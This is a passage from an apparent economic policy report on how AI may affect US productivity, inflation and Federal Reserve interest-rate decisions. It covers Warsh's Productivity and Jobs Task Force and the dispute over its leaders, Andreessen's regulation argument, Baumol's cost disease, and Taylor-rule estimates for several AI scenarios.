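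The effect on the statistics also depends on how physicians use the time they save. Output rises if they see more patients. If they instead stop writing notes at home in the evening, their lives get better, but measured productivity may not change, because the official figures may never have counted those hours.

Patrick Collison of Stripe told Warsh that the number of new businesses starting on Stripe's payment platform each week had doubled in a year, a surge without precedent in the company's 15-year history. Because this is a count rather than an estimate of productivity, it is less open to wishful thinking. But it includes businesses that may soon close, and some may be one person selling an app. Stripe may also have won customers who would once have used a competitor. A similar jump in official figures for new firms with employees would be much stronger evidence.

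Reports like these can show what is possible but not what is typical. If Affirm really builds software at a fifth of the old cost, other companies could in principle do the same, and economists who assume small savings on programming would have to revise their estimates. But the San Francisco Fed's title for the panel with Levchin and Collison began "At the Frontier", and executives who had tried AI and given up on it were unlikely to be invited. Levchin and Collison also have companies to promote.

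The executives' reports and the surveys can both be accurate. If 2 percent of workers became five times as productive and nothing changed for the rest, 98 percent would report no effect.

### Whether new firms could overtake slow ones

Startups have no old processes to redesign. Brown reported that they are more willing than established companies to let AI develop products and fix bugs on its own, which could let them grow faster with fewer employees. If enough startups took business from older competitors, the reluctance of established firms would slow adoption much less.

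The survey data weakly support this. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger firms. In the October Census data, firms with one to four employees used AI slightly more than firms with five to nineteen, although use otherwise rises with firm size.

The main limit is that new firms are small. American firms up to five years old employ roughly a tenth of private-sector workers. If a quarter of these firms organized themselves around AI and became 50 percent more productive than the firms they replace, average productivity would rise by about 1.25 percent over five years, or 0.25 percentage points a year. If all of them did, the gain would be one percentage point a year, as much as Warsh's favorable scenario might require. But then new restaurants and builders would have to organize themselves around AI, as well as new software companies.

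Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that almost all the productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from new stores displacing less productive ones, rather than from improvements at existing stores. Many of the new stores belonged to large chains that already had money, suppliers and a method that worked. The firms that overtake slow adopters of AI may likewise be established companies entering new markets rather than startups.

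New competitors can also speed up adoption even if they stay small. An insurer that would have waited another year for better AI may reorganize now if a startup begins to undercut its prices. This pressure exists only where startups can enter the market, and the law often makes that difficult in fields such as health care.

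## The task force and the argument that regulated industries will limit AI

The last session in San Francisco was about legal barriers to AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Warsh that these barriers would keep AI out of much of the economy, so growth might hardly change. His opinion carries more weight than the other speakers' because he co-leads the Productivity and Jobs Task Force and will help write its advice to the FOMC.

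### The task force and its leaders

The task force is one of five that Warsh announced on 17 June, and the Federal Reserve (2026) named their leaders on 9 July. The other four deal with the Fed's communications, its holdings of bonds and other assets, its data, and its understanding of inflation. Each task force has three outside leaders, supported by Fed staff, and reports to the FOMC. Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations* (2026) called the exercise the most consequential review of US monetary policy since at least 2012, when the Fed adopted a formal inflation target.

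The Productivity and Jobs group has to assess the economic impact of general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, like electricity. Warsh wanted to know whether AI would bring a "productivity miracle" or take effect slowly, and whether it would make it easier or harder to keep prices stable, according to Reuters' *Warsh to attend Fed jobs and productivity task force hearing* (2026).

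Andreessen co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which raised more than $15 billion for new funds in January. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth and innovation, is on leave at Anthropic. Asha Sharma is an executive vice president at Microsoft and runs its Xbox business.

In June Warsh hoped that "most, if not all" of the groups would finish by the end of the year (Federal Reserve's *Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*, 2026). By October he expected only some of them to finish by then. The FOMC will probably receive the advice on the Fed's bond holdings early in the first quarter of 2027 (Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year*, 2026). Thomas Hoenig, a former president of the Kansas City Fed, predicted that the productivity group would take longer because its research was difficult (Washington Examiner's *Warsh's task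 forces are set to transform the Fed*, 2026). As of early December, the productivity group appears not to have published a report.

Warsh said at Jackson Hole that the task force's recommendations would not affect current interest-rate decisions, but he has used the group to avoid questions about the present. When a reporter asked whether AI investment was more likely to raise demand or productivity, he answered that "we have a task force for that", according to American Banker's *We have a task force for that*. The FOMC can't wait for the task force's answer because it has to keep setting interest rates.

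### The dispute over its leaders

Democratic senators objected that all three leaders stand to gain from AI. At a hearing on 15 July, Tina Smith of Minnesota said that Andreessen had made billions from AI and donated heavily to President Trump, that Sharma had recently overseen thousands of layoffs at Xbox, and that Jones was working for one of the most powerful AI companies. FedScoop's *Fed won't outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* (2026) reported that she asked who would speak for working people.

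Warsh called this a fair question. He cited Jones's research on how technology shocks affect labor markets and promised the group would hear from workers and employers. "We haven't outsourced this decision to three people," he said, adding that he and his 18 colleagues would still make the decisions.

In August, six senators, including Elizabeth Warren and Raphael Warnock, used the *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026) to ask him to add people who represent workers and have no financial ties to AI. Warsh had told reporters that he wanted each group to have a "family fight" between people who disagreed. The senators answered that three people with financial interests in the same industry couldn't provide one.

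The economist Ethan Harris complained instead, in *My Warsh decoder ring*, that all three leaders already agreed with Warsh that AI would let the economy grow faster without inflation, so they had no need to meet.

Andreessen's speech in November counts against Harris's prediction, because he warned that growth might not speed up at all. But it doesn't remove the senators' concern. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies the greatest threat to technology startups. The argument that regulation is what holds AI back therefore suits his firm, even though it supports a pessimistic view of growth. The Fed's page on the task forces lists no ethics or recusal terms, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed*.

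Jones, the group's only economist, attended the San Francisco conference but did not speak. According to Brown (2026), in *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI*, Andreessen said this was because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. US securities law limits what a company may say before such a sale, in case it amounts to advertising the shares. The senators had a different concern about Jones's employer, which was that it might bias his advice.

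Warsh has only partly kept his promise to hear from the people affected. The San Francisco Fed's agenda included no union leader or ordinary employee, although Cecilia Rouse is a labor economist and Gina Raimondo's organization studies displaced workers.

The best defense of the group is that it has no power. Axios' *Fed task forces are led by outsiders with chops* (2026) said its influence depends on persuading the FOMC, and quoted two analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI who found the leadership of every task force "serious and broadly balanced". Rugaber (2026), in *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations*, reported that Fed-watchers saw the task forces as a sign that Warsh wanted to persuade his colleagues rather than impose changes. This protects the Fed against bad recommendations, which the committee can reject, but less against concerns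 that nobody raises.

### Andreessen's argument

Andreessen told the conference that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" by AI's economic impact. He divided the economy into fast and slow sectors. Fast sectors, such as consumer electronics, media and commodity goods, adopt new technology quickly, and their prices fall. Slow sectors, which include health care, education, housing, law and government, "are not legally allowed to have rapid change".

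He said, for example, that a machine can't get a medical degree, prescribe drugs or join the bar. He also argued that governments restrict supply in the slow sectors while subsidizing demand. It is hard to build houses or open hospitals, and when voters complain about the cost, Washington offers student loans and housing subsidies. "So, of course, prices can only go up," he said.

Because AI can't transform these industries, Andreessen expects it to destroy fewer jobs than people fear. But he said one could also view this as very negative, because productivity might not grow much either: "We may just continue to stagnate."

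He sounded more hopeful a year earlier. In a podcast that Fortune (2025) reported on, he said that if AI caused a huge surge in productivity, goods would become so plentiful that their prices would collapse and people could buy much more with their money. The two positions are compatible because the earlier one depended on a surge that he now expects only in part of the economy.

### Baumol's cost disease

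Andreessen's argument resembles one that the economist William Baumol developed in the 1960s, first with William Bowen in a study of the performing arts. A string quartet takes four people about as long to play as it did in Beethoven's day, so their productivity barely rises. But their pay has to rise, because otherwise they would take jobs in industries where productivity and pay have grown. Concerts therefore get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. This is called Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects teaching, nursing and other work that consists mostly of a person's time.

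The disease can slow the whole economy, because:

overall productivity growth ≈ fast sector's share × its growth + slow sector's share × its growth

Suppose, with invented figures, that productivity grows 6 percent a year in a fast sector with 30 percent of spending, and 0.5 percent a year in a slow sector with the other 70 percent. Overall growth is 1.8 + 0.35 = 2.15 percent. If the fast sector's share falls to 15 percent, overall growth drops to 0.9 + 0.425, or about 1.3 percent, even though productivity in each sector is growing as fast as before.

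The share falls because people don't buy enough extra to make up for lower prices. If the price of televisions halves and people buy 20 percent more of them, spending on televisions falls by 40 percent. How quickly the share falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. At an elasticity of zero, they keep buying the two sectors' products in fixed proportions, while at one they switch just enough to keep the shares of spending constant.

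| Elasticity of substitution | Fast sector's share after 10 years | Overall growth after 10 years | Years until the share halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 percent | 1.6 percent | 17 |
| 0.5 | 25 percent | 1.9 percent | 33 |
| 1 | 30 percent | 2.15 percent | never |
| 1.5 | 36 percent | 2.5 percent | never |

Cost disease is therefore a slow process, and it occurs only if the elasticity is below one. William Nordhaus estimated in 2008 that it had reduced US productivity growth by a little over half a percentage point a year in the second half of the twentieth century. Georg Duernecker, Berthold Herrendorf and Ákos Valentinyi later predicted a smaller effect, because they found that people switch fairly easily between services with fast and slow productivity growth. AI may make such switching easier. For example, licensing rules don't stop someone from asking a chatbot about a rash instead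 of visiting a doctor, which is a switch from Andreessen's slow sector to his fast one.

### Weak links

Jones's own research supports a similar conclusion for a different reason. When a product needs several inputs that can't replace each other, the worst one limits output. A factory with good machines still produces little if the electricity keeps failing. In a 2011 article, Jones used these limiting inputs, or weak links, to help explain why poor countries are so poor.

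The same reasoning applies to time. Suppose a developer needs 40 weeks to design an apartment building and 60 weeks to get the permits. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the total falls from 100 weeks to 64. Making the design instant would save only another four weeks, while halving the wait for permits would save 30.

Cost disease builds up over decades as spending shifts, but a weak link limits the gains from AI immediately. Some weak links are not legal restrictions. For example, economists described to Warsh delays inside firms that repealing a law would not shorten.

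Jones and Christopher Tonetti applied the idea to AI in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, automation speeds up growth, but so slowly that output in 2040 is only about 4 percent higher than it would have been without the acceleration. Their result is less pessimistic than the stagnation Andreessen describes, and they reach it without assuming that regulation stops anyone from using AI.

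### Whether regulation is the main obstacle

Baumol thought the slow sectors were slow because of the nature of their work, but Andreessen blames the law. If Andreessen is right, legislators could speed up growth by changing it.

The evidence for his argument is strongest in housing. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that output per construction worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. The decline is hard to blame on the nature of the work, since builders now have better tools. Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and co-authors traced part of the problem to land-use rules, which keep projects small and so prevent building firms from growing large enough to be efficient. Evidence also supports his point about subsidies. David Lucca, Taylor Nadauld and Karen Shen estimated that when the government let students borrow more in subsidized loans, colleges raised tuition by about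 60 cents for each extra dollar. This explains why college is expensive but doesn't explain the slow improvement in teaching.

Baumol's explanation fits health care and education as a whole better. In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (2019), Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok examined decades of rising costs in both sectors and concluded that the main cause was rising pay for skilled workers in jobs where productivity grows slowly. They did not find regulation to be a major cause. The cost of string quartet performances has also risen, although the musicians need no license.

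Andreessen can reply that this evidence predates AI. A rule that only doctors may prescribe drugs barely reduced productivity when no machine could prescribe well. Once a machine can, the same rule may become the main obstacle to productivity growth. This is a good reply, and it implies that regulation should matter more as AI improves.

The law is also less rigid than he suggested. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system can renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The Food and Drug Administration has authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them in radiology. Most lightly regulated firms also don't yet use AI intensively, which suggests that regulation isn't the main obstacle everywhere.

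### The counterexample from hospitals

Brown pointed out that executives at the conference reported gains in the industries Andreessen called resistant. The clearest example was the health system Providence, where AI already saves some physicians hours of paperwork. Using AI this way required no change in the law, because the physician still examines the patient and remains responsible for the record.

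Regulated industries contain a lot of work like this. Hospitals schedule appointments, bill insurers and order supplies, and schools and law firms have similar tasks. Suppose paperwork makes up 20 percent of health care's costs and AI cuts it by a quarter over ten years. Total costs then fall by 5 percent, which adds about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. In the two-sector example, that would double the slow sector's growth.

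If the whole slow sector did the same, overall growth would rise by about 0.35 points a year. The fast sector would have to speed up by about 1.2 points to have the same effect. Modest improvements in hospitals and schools can therefore matter as much as large ones in software, which is the main weakness in Andreessen's argument. Licensing stops AI from replacing doctors, but hospitals can still use AI in most of their work.

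The gain might not last, however. Once AI has done all the paperwork it can, the remaining work is what the law requires or patients want a person to do. Hospitals also don't always turn savings into lower costs. If insurers use AI to reject more claims and hospitals use it to appeal the rejections, both may process far more paperwork while hospitals treat no more patients.

### Which scenario the argument makes likelier

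Lichtenberg described Andreessen's outcome as one the Fed "hasn't quite laid out". It differs from Warsh's third scenario because AI may work very well, but most industries don't allow its use.

His argument is strongest against the favorable scenario, which requires growth to stay above its long-run average. But even in his own two-sector economy, stagnation could take a long time. Suppose AI doubles the fast sector's growth to 12 percent and does nothing for the slow sector. Overall growth rises from 2.15 to almost 4 percent. It falls back to about 2.2 percent only when the fast sector's share has halved, which takes about 8 years with an elasticity of zero and 16 with an elasticity of 0.5. A Fed official would see a boom for most of that time. Growth would disappoint from the start only if AI did little even for the fast sectors, and regulation doesn't explain why that would happen.

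If the argument is correct, a fall in share prices is more likely, provided investors have counted on AI transforming hospitals, schools and construction. If investors expected half of an AI company's profits to come from these industries and those profits never arrived, its shares could lose about half their value, however good its models were.

Its effect on displacement is less clear. Andreessen is probably right that licensing would protect doctors and lawyers. But when the fast sector's share of spending halves, many of its workers have to find jobs elsewhere. If the sector's share of employment matches its share of spending, 15 percent of the labor force, or about 25 million people, would move to the slow sector. That is 1.6 million people a year over 16 years, or 3.2 million a year over 8 years, compared with the 1.1 million a year implied by McKinsey's estimate. Some of this shift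 would happen painlessly, as older workers retire and young people choose other careers. The remaining workers would need jobs in health care, education and law, where the licensing rules that protect existing workers from AI also keep out laid-off programmers.

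## Inflation and interest rates, which the speech left out

Warsh did not mention inflation in his San Francisco speech, as the Associated Press pointed out, although many of his colleagues blame data center construction for faster price increases. New figures had just shown inflation rising, and the FOMC's next decision on interest rates was about three weeks away. The omission matters because the Fed can't set interest rates based on growth and unemployment alone.

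He gave no reason for leaving it out. At Jackson Hole he had said that the Fed's "predominant focus right now should be on prices", so he regarded inflation as a problem.

### Inflation and the Fed's rate in late 2026

The Fed's 2 percent target applies to the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which covers nearly everything households buy. Officials also follow core inflation, which leaves out food and energy because their prices swing so much. Core prices rose 3.3 percent in the year to October, up from 3.1 percent in September, according to ABC News' *Fed interest rate hike anticipated with inflation remaining stubbornly persistent* (2026). When Warsh spoke in August, the latest figure including food and energy was 3.7 percent. Price increases were also widespread. Warsh noted then that 54 percent of the goods and services in the index had gone up by more than 3 percent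 in a year, compared with 32 percent in the two decades before the pandemic.

On 16 September, the FOMC voted 12 to 0 to raise its interest rate range from 3.5–3.75 percent to 3.75–4 percent (Rogers 2026, *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*). This was the first increase in three years, and policymakers projected no cuts through 2027 (Roytburg 2026, *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*). Warsh justified the increase by citing a stronger economy, high inflation and geopolitical "hot spots" (EY 2026, *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16*).

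In October the committee left the rate unchanged, though Governor Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, the president of the Cleveland Fed, voted to raise it again. Rainey (2026), in *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*, reported that Warsh mostly avoided explaining why the Fed hadn't raised the rate. But he said he wasn't worried that strong growth was causing too much inflation, partly because productivity was growing.

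The minutes of the October meeting showed that nearly all officials expected a quarter-point increase in December, according to ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026), and investors put the odds at nearly 95 percent. The increase would bring the rate to about 4.1 percent. Governor Christopher Waller wanted half a point and thought several more increases might be necessary, while President Trump was demanding cuts. A "vast majority" of the 19 policymakers worried that inflation could persist even if fuel prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and the AI buildout faded.

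### How the buildout raises prices

AI raises demand before it raises supply, as Warsh had said in Bangkok. Suppose AI spending raises total demand by 1 percent and keeps it there, while AI adds 0.25 percent a year to what the economy can produce. After a year, the extra demand exceeds the extra capacity by 0.75 percentage points, and the gap takes four years to close. Optimism can widen the gap, because shareholders spend some of their gains and firms invest in anticipation of a boom.

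Alberto Musalem, the president of the St. Louis Fed, compared the promise of AI to what economists call a news shock. Musalem (2026) explained in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* that good news about future supply can increase spending today, whether or not the news is true. If AI later disappoints, the extra demand will already have pushed up prices.

The effect is clearest in memory chips. *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that JPMorgan economists estimated some would cost as much as 400 percent more by the end of 2026 than in 2024. In June, Apple raised the prices of laptops and iPads by about 15 to 25 percent and blamed demand from data centers. One MacBook went from $1,699 to $1,999.

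Computers and similar equipment used to hold inflation down. Prices of video and information-processing equipment fell 6.5 percent a year from 2015 to 2019, but were up 12.2 percent in July 2026. These figures come from The News International's *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026), which describes a Minneapolis Fed study. The study found that AI demand had added about 0.4 percentage points to core inflation, and tariffs 0.2 to 0.4 points.

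Megan Peters, an economist at Goldman Sachs, reached a similar result. In July she estimated that AI was adding a little over 0.2 points to core inflation and would add 0.5 points by the end of the year, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Most of the effect comes from the price category for software and accessories, which depends heavily on the cost of memory. She expected prices in this category to be rising by about 30 percent a year in November, adding 0.36 points to core inflation, which implies that the category makes up only about 1.2 percent of the index. Its weight is smaller in other rich economies, where the peak effect averages about 0.05 points.

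Peters attributed another 0.08 points to electricity, since data centers already use about 6 percent of the country's power. Core inflation leaves out households' power bills, so this effect would have to come from businesses passing on higher costs. Households' bills have risen much more than the national average where data centers are concentrated.

By these estimates, AI is a real cause of inflation, but not the main one. Core inflation in July was 3.3 percent, or 1.3 points above the target. Subtracting 0.4 points for AI and 0.3 for tariffs leaves 2.6 percent, which is still above the target. But the estimates may miss part of AI's effect. If the buildout makes electricians more expensive, homeowners pay more for repairs, and a study of equipment prices won't count that increase.

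In July, Fed officials disagreed about how far the effect had spread. Several thought it was limited to a few categories, while several others thought AI investment was already raising prices more broadly or soon would, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Some had reported price increases for steel and software as well as chips, and several had noted large pay increases for electricians, machinists and engineers.

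The disagreement matters because a one-time price increase raises inflation only temporarily. If memory chips double in price and then stay there, they add nothing to annual inflation a year later. The Fed could reasonably ignore such an increase, since a higher interest rate takes many months to affect prices. If the buildout instead causes excess demand across the economy, waiting allows inflation to spread.

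Federal Reserve officials' views on AI and inflation have shifted over the year. In February Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed saw no new inflation pressure from AI investment, according to investingLive (2026). By June many policymakers expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up technology and electricity prices, according to the Federal Reserve's minutes. Most also described scenarios in which strong AI demand, tariffs or the conflict in the Middle East kept inflation high, and almost all of those officials thought such a scenario would probably require higher interest rates.

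Four days before Warsh's speech, Daly (2026), who will vote on the FOMC in 2027, said the economy was in "a technology-driven growth boom" in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum*. She said policymakers have to watch inflation in judging AI, along with growth, productivity and the labor market. She also showed that productivity growth didn't yet match the boom that followed electrification.

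### The argument that AI allows lower rates

Warsh's case rests on costs. When people produce more per hour, a firm can pay them more without raising its prices:

growth in labor cost per unit ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in labor productivity

If pay rises by 4 percent a year and productivity by 1.5 percent, the labor cost of each unit of output rises by 2.5 percent. If productivity grows by 2.5 percent instead, that cost rises by only 1.5 percent, and competition should push firms to raise prices more slowly. In such an economy, fast growth isn't a sign of overheating, and a central bank that raises interest rates in response would destroy jobs needlessly.

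In a November 2025 article, Warsh described AI as an important force for lower inflation, and he was still calling for rate cuts when Trump nominated him in January. Some officials already at the Fed were also optimistic about a productivity boom and lower inflation, according to BusinessWorld's *Fed minutes show officials grappling with policy split*. The minutes, from the January meeting, also recorded worries about the financial risks of AI investment.

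In a University of Chicago Clark Center poll of 45 economists, almost 60 percent thought AI would lower inflation and the neutral interest rate by less than 0.2 percentage points over two years, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

Warsh has since voted to raise rates, so he evidently doesn't think AI justifies cuts while inflation is this high. At Jackson Hole he also weakened the argument from labor costs by saying that wage growth had long been an unreliable guide to future inflation. If he is right, slower growth in labor costs is less reassuring. But he still relies on part of the argument. In October he used productivity to explain why strong growth didn't worry him.

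Another argument for low rates is that cheap credit helps firms invest in AI and so brings the productivity gains sooner. Musalem thought this required too much faith that AI would raise productivity and that the Fed could noticeably affect investment in it. He also warned that low rates could backfire. If investors stop believing that inflation will return to 2 percent, they demand higher interest on long-term loans, which makes data centers more expensive to finance even though the Fed's own rate is low.

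### The argument that AI requires higher rates

The opposing argument concerns the inflation-adjusted neutral rate, which economists write as r*. A simple textbook version is:

r* = ρ + σ × g

In this equation, g is the expected growth of income per person, ρ measures how impatient people are, and σ measures how strongly they want to spread their spending evenly over time. People who expect to be much richer in ten years want to spend some of that money now, so they borrow more or save less. Firms also want to borrow, because new equipment promises higher profits. The interest rate then has to rise to keep spending within what the economy can currently produce. If σ is 1, an extra percentage point of growth raises r* by one percentage point.

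Anna Paulson, the president of the Philadelphia Fed, applied this reasoning to AI in her March speech. She matched each of her three productivity scenarios to a long-run interest rate that FOMC members had projected. The last column shows r*, which is that rate minus 2 percent inflation.

| Paulson's scenario | Long-run productivity growth | Long-run interest rate | r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent gains fade | 1 to 1.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 0.5 percent |
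| AI surge for several years, then normal growth | about 2.25 percent | 3.1 percent | 1.1 percent |
| AI raises growth for good | above 2.25 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.5 percent |

Between the top two rows, growth rises by about one point and r* by 0.6 points, so growth affects r* less than in the textbook version. Paulson chose these rates as plausible illustrations, so they aren't evidence of how large the effect is.

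Even a range this narrow leaves the Fed unsure whether it is slowing the economy or stimulating it. In late 2026 its rate was about 3.9 percent and core inflation was 3.3 percent, so the inflation-adjusted rate was roughly 0.6 percent. That is about neutral if r* is 0.5 percent. It stimulates the economy if r* is higher, since it is half a point below an r* of 1.1 percent and almost a full point below an r* of 1.5 percent.

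Musalem explained that both sides of the dispute can be right, depending on how long the faster growth lasts. A temporary gain cuts firms' costs but gives people little reason to expect much higher incomes later, so inflation falls and the Fed can lower its rate. If growth stays high, spending rises more and for longer, which can outweigh the lower costs. The Fed then has to raise its rate to prevent inflation.

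This is awkward for Warsh, because growth stays high in his favorable scenario, and the neutral rate rises when high growth lasts. A brief productivity surge would support lower interest rates better than the transformation he hopes for.

AI could also lower the neutral rate. Musalem noted that some research suggests AI could shift income from workers to the owners of capital, who save much of what they earn. If it does, the extra saving would push interest rates down, and Warsh's displacement scenario might have a lower neutral rate than his favorable one, even with equally fast growth.

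Paulson also worried that professional forecasters outside the Fed mostly agreed about the long-run interest rate, even though they disagreed widely about productivity. FOMC members' estimates of that rate had spread out since the pandemic, as one would expect when nobody knows how productive AI will be. If many investors share the forecasters' view and it turns out to be wrong, bond prices could move sharply when those investors change their minds.

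She advised the Fed to base its patience on current inflation. If inflation were at 2 percent, she would be comfortable waiting to see whether a surge in growth raised prices, but after years of above-target inflation she would give more weight to the risk of overheating. Musalem agreed, arguing that keeping rates too high is an easier mistake to correct than tolerating inflation. If the Fed keeps rates high and the productivity gains arrive, it can cut later. But if it tolerates inflation and the gains never arrive, it is left with high inflation and a public that no longer trusts it to bring prices under control. High rates do harm in the meantime, however, and most of it may fall on workers who lose their jobs.

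### What Greenspan did in the 1990s

Supporters of Warsh's argument often cite Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006. By 1996 the economy was growing quickly, unemployment was low, and many of his colleagues expected inflation to rise. Greenspan noticed that profits were growing although firms were barely raising prices. This made sense if workers were producing more per hour, but the official statistics showed little improvement. He concluded that the statistics were missing gains from computers and persuaded the committee to wait before raising interest rates.

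He turned out to be right about productivity. Apart from a quarter-point increase in March 1997, the FOMC kept its rate unchanged until the autumn of 1998. Unemployment fell from about 5.5 percent in 1996 to about 4 percent in 2000, and inflation stayed low. Paulson judged that the committee's patience had been justified.

But the interest rate was already much higher when Greenspan's Fed held off on raising it. Musalem pointed out that the rate stayed above 5 percent while core consumer price inflation fell from around 3 percent toward 2 percent. The inflation-adjusted rate was therefore above 3 percent, compared with about 0.6 percent in late 2026. The precedent supports not raising rates when growth is strong and inflation is falling, but it doesn't support cutting them when inflation is above target.

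The Fed cut its rate in 1998 in response to financial crises in Asia, Russia and Brazil and the collapse of LTCM, a large American hedge fund. It began raising the rate again less than a year later and had raised it to 6.5 percent by May 2000. Two members of Greenspan's committee, Laurence Meyer and Al Broaddus, argued at the time that faster productivity growth raises the interest rate the economy needs.

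Economists also disagree about how much of the low inflation in the 1990s was due to productivity. The government's finances were improving, trade was expanding, and the recession in Asia made commodities cheaper. Musalem thought such forces were now absent or working in the opposite direction. Computer prices also fell rapidly in the 1990s, so the investment boom itself helped hold inflation down, whereas the AI boom is making computers more expensive.

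Paulson stressed the Fed's credibility. Greenspan's predecessor, Paul Volcker, had brought down the high inflation of the 1970s but caused a severe recession in doing so, and inflation was about 2 percent during Greenspan's experiment. Businesses and investors trusted the Fed to act if prices started rising quickly. When Paulson spoke in March, inflation had been above target for six years by her count, so people might be less willing to trust the Fed.

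Policymakers made the opposite mistake in the 1970s. According to Musalem, they overestimated productivity growth and blamed inflation on oil. His staff put the probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth at only 25 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The strong third quarter would probably raise that estimate, but Greenspan also had to decide before the data were clear, and if he had been wrong, his patience would look like the mistake of the 1970s.

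Oxford Economics' *Can Fed's new chair Warsh pull off a Greenspan?* (2026) mostly accepted the comparison, agreeing that supply was expanding much as it had under Greenspan. But it warned that large rate cuts could still overheat the economy and inflate bubbles, which would make the next downturn worse. The dot-com crash gives some support to this warning, although low interest rates were hardly the only cause of the crash, since rates in the late 1990s were not especially low.

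### What the Taylor rule gives for each scenario

In 1993 the Stanford economist John Taylor proposed a simple formula that described the Fed's decisions fairly well:

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

Here i is the Fed's interest rate and π is inflation. The output gap is measured in percent and is negative when the economy has slack. An extra percentage point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points, so borrowing gets more expensive even after adjusting for inflation.

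With r* at 1.1 percent, core inflation at 3.3 percent and no output gap, the formula gives 1.1 + 3.3 + 0.65 = 5.05 percent for late 2026, more than a point above the Fed's actual rate. But if the effects of AI and tariffs on prices are temporary, it is better to subtract them and use an inflation rate of 2.6 percent. The formula then gives 1.1 + 2.6 + 0.3 = 4.0 percent, almost exactly the actual rate. The Fed's rate therefore looks about right if those price increases end on their own, and much too low if they don't.

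The table applies the rule to Warsh's scenarios and to a buildout that raises demand but not supply. The inputs are illustrative. The values of r* come from Paulson's range. The output gap in the displacement scenario assumes a 1.5-point rise in unemployment, with each point corresponding to 2 percent of output. The gap in the AI bust comes from the earlier estimate for a 30 percent fall in share prices and a halving of AI investment.

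| Case | r* | Inflation | Output gap | Taylor rule rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Shared growth, inflation falls | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Shared growth, inflation stays | 1.5 | 3.3 | 0 | 5.45 |
| Displacement, unemployment is slack | 1.5 | 3.3 | −3 | 3.95 |
| Displacement, unemployment is structural | 1.5 | 3.3 | 0 | 5.45 |
| AI bust, inflation falls | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.2 | 2.15 |
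| AI bust, inflation stays | 0.5 | 3.3 | −2.2 | 3.35 |
| Buildout raises only demand | 1.1 | 3.8 | 1 | 6.30 |

In the favorable scenario, the higher r* adds 0.4 points to the rate given by the rule, and a fall in inflation of about 0.27 points would cancel that. The rate would fall if AI lowered inflation by more than this and rise if AI lowered it by less. Nothing Warsh said about this scenario indicates which would happen.

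The direction of interest rates is just as uncertain with displaced workers, but for a different reason. If the unemployed could fill the available jobs once spending picked up, the rule gives 3.95 percent. If their unemployment is structural, there is no output gap and the rule gives 5.45 percent, the same as in a shared boom in which inflation stays high. The rule leaves out people whom lower interest rates can't help. If inequality lowered r*, both figures would be lower.

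The AI bust is the only one of Warsh's scenarios in which the direction of interest rates is fairly clear. The rule would give a lower rate than it does now unless inflation rose to about 4.4 percent. Even so, the actual cut might be small, because the Fed's rate is already well below the rule's. If inflation stayed at 3.3 percent, the Fed would have to cut by only about half a point to reach the rule's new rate of 3.35 percent.

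A buildout that raises only demand requires a higher interest rate. A successful AI boom might also raise only demand in its first years, before the productivity gains arrive. The Fed might therefore have to raise rates and then lower them again within the same favorable scenario.

Warsh would object to relying on these numbers. At Jackson Hole he rejected such formulas and noted that the Fed can only infer what is happening to supply. The table partly supports him, because small changes in numbers that nobody can observe move the rate by a point or more. Taylor assumed an r* of 2 percent, which would raise the late-2026 result to 5.95 percent. But any other way of setting the rate depends on the same unknowns, and the rule at least makes the assumptions visible.

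It also shows where rates would settle once inflation was back at 2 percent and the output gap had closed. If AI raised growth permanently, the rule would give 3.5 percent with Paulson's figures, a little below the rate in late 2026. It would give 2.5 percent if AI disappointed and growth returned to the pace of the 2010s. Mortgage rates in the 2030s may therefore be lower if AI fails than if it brings the boom Warsh describes.

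## How the Fed could tell which scenario is unfolding

In the Taylor-rule calculations, the interest rate differs by up to three percentage points between Warsh's scenarios, so it matters how soon the Fed can tell them apart. The table gives the likely effect of each scenario on seven measures. "Bust" is the scenario in which AI disappoints, and the last column lists the scenarios that would look alike at first. Warsh mentioned only some of these measures, and the other entries follow from the economics of each scenario.

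| Measure | Shared growth | Displacement | Bust | Infrastructure attack | Alike at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Stays high | Stays high | Falls back to its old pace | Drops briefly, then rebounds | Shared growth, displacement |
| Unemployment | Stays low | Rises gradually | Rises quickly | Rises briefly, if at all | Displacement, bust |
| Job finding | Steady | Falls, though vacancies hold up | Falls along with vacancies | Dips briefly | Displacement, bust |
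| Wages | Keep up with productivity | Lag behind productivity | Slow in most industries | Change little | Displacement, bust |
| Profits | Rise | Rise faster | Fall | Fall where systems are down | Shared growth, displacement |
| Share prices | Rise | Rise | Fall and stay down | Fall suddenly, may recover | Bust, attack |
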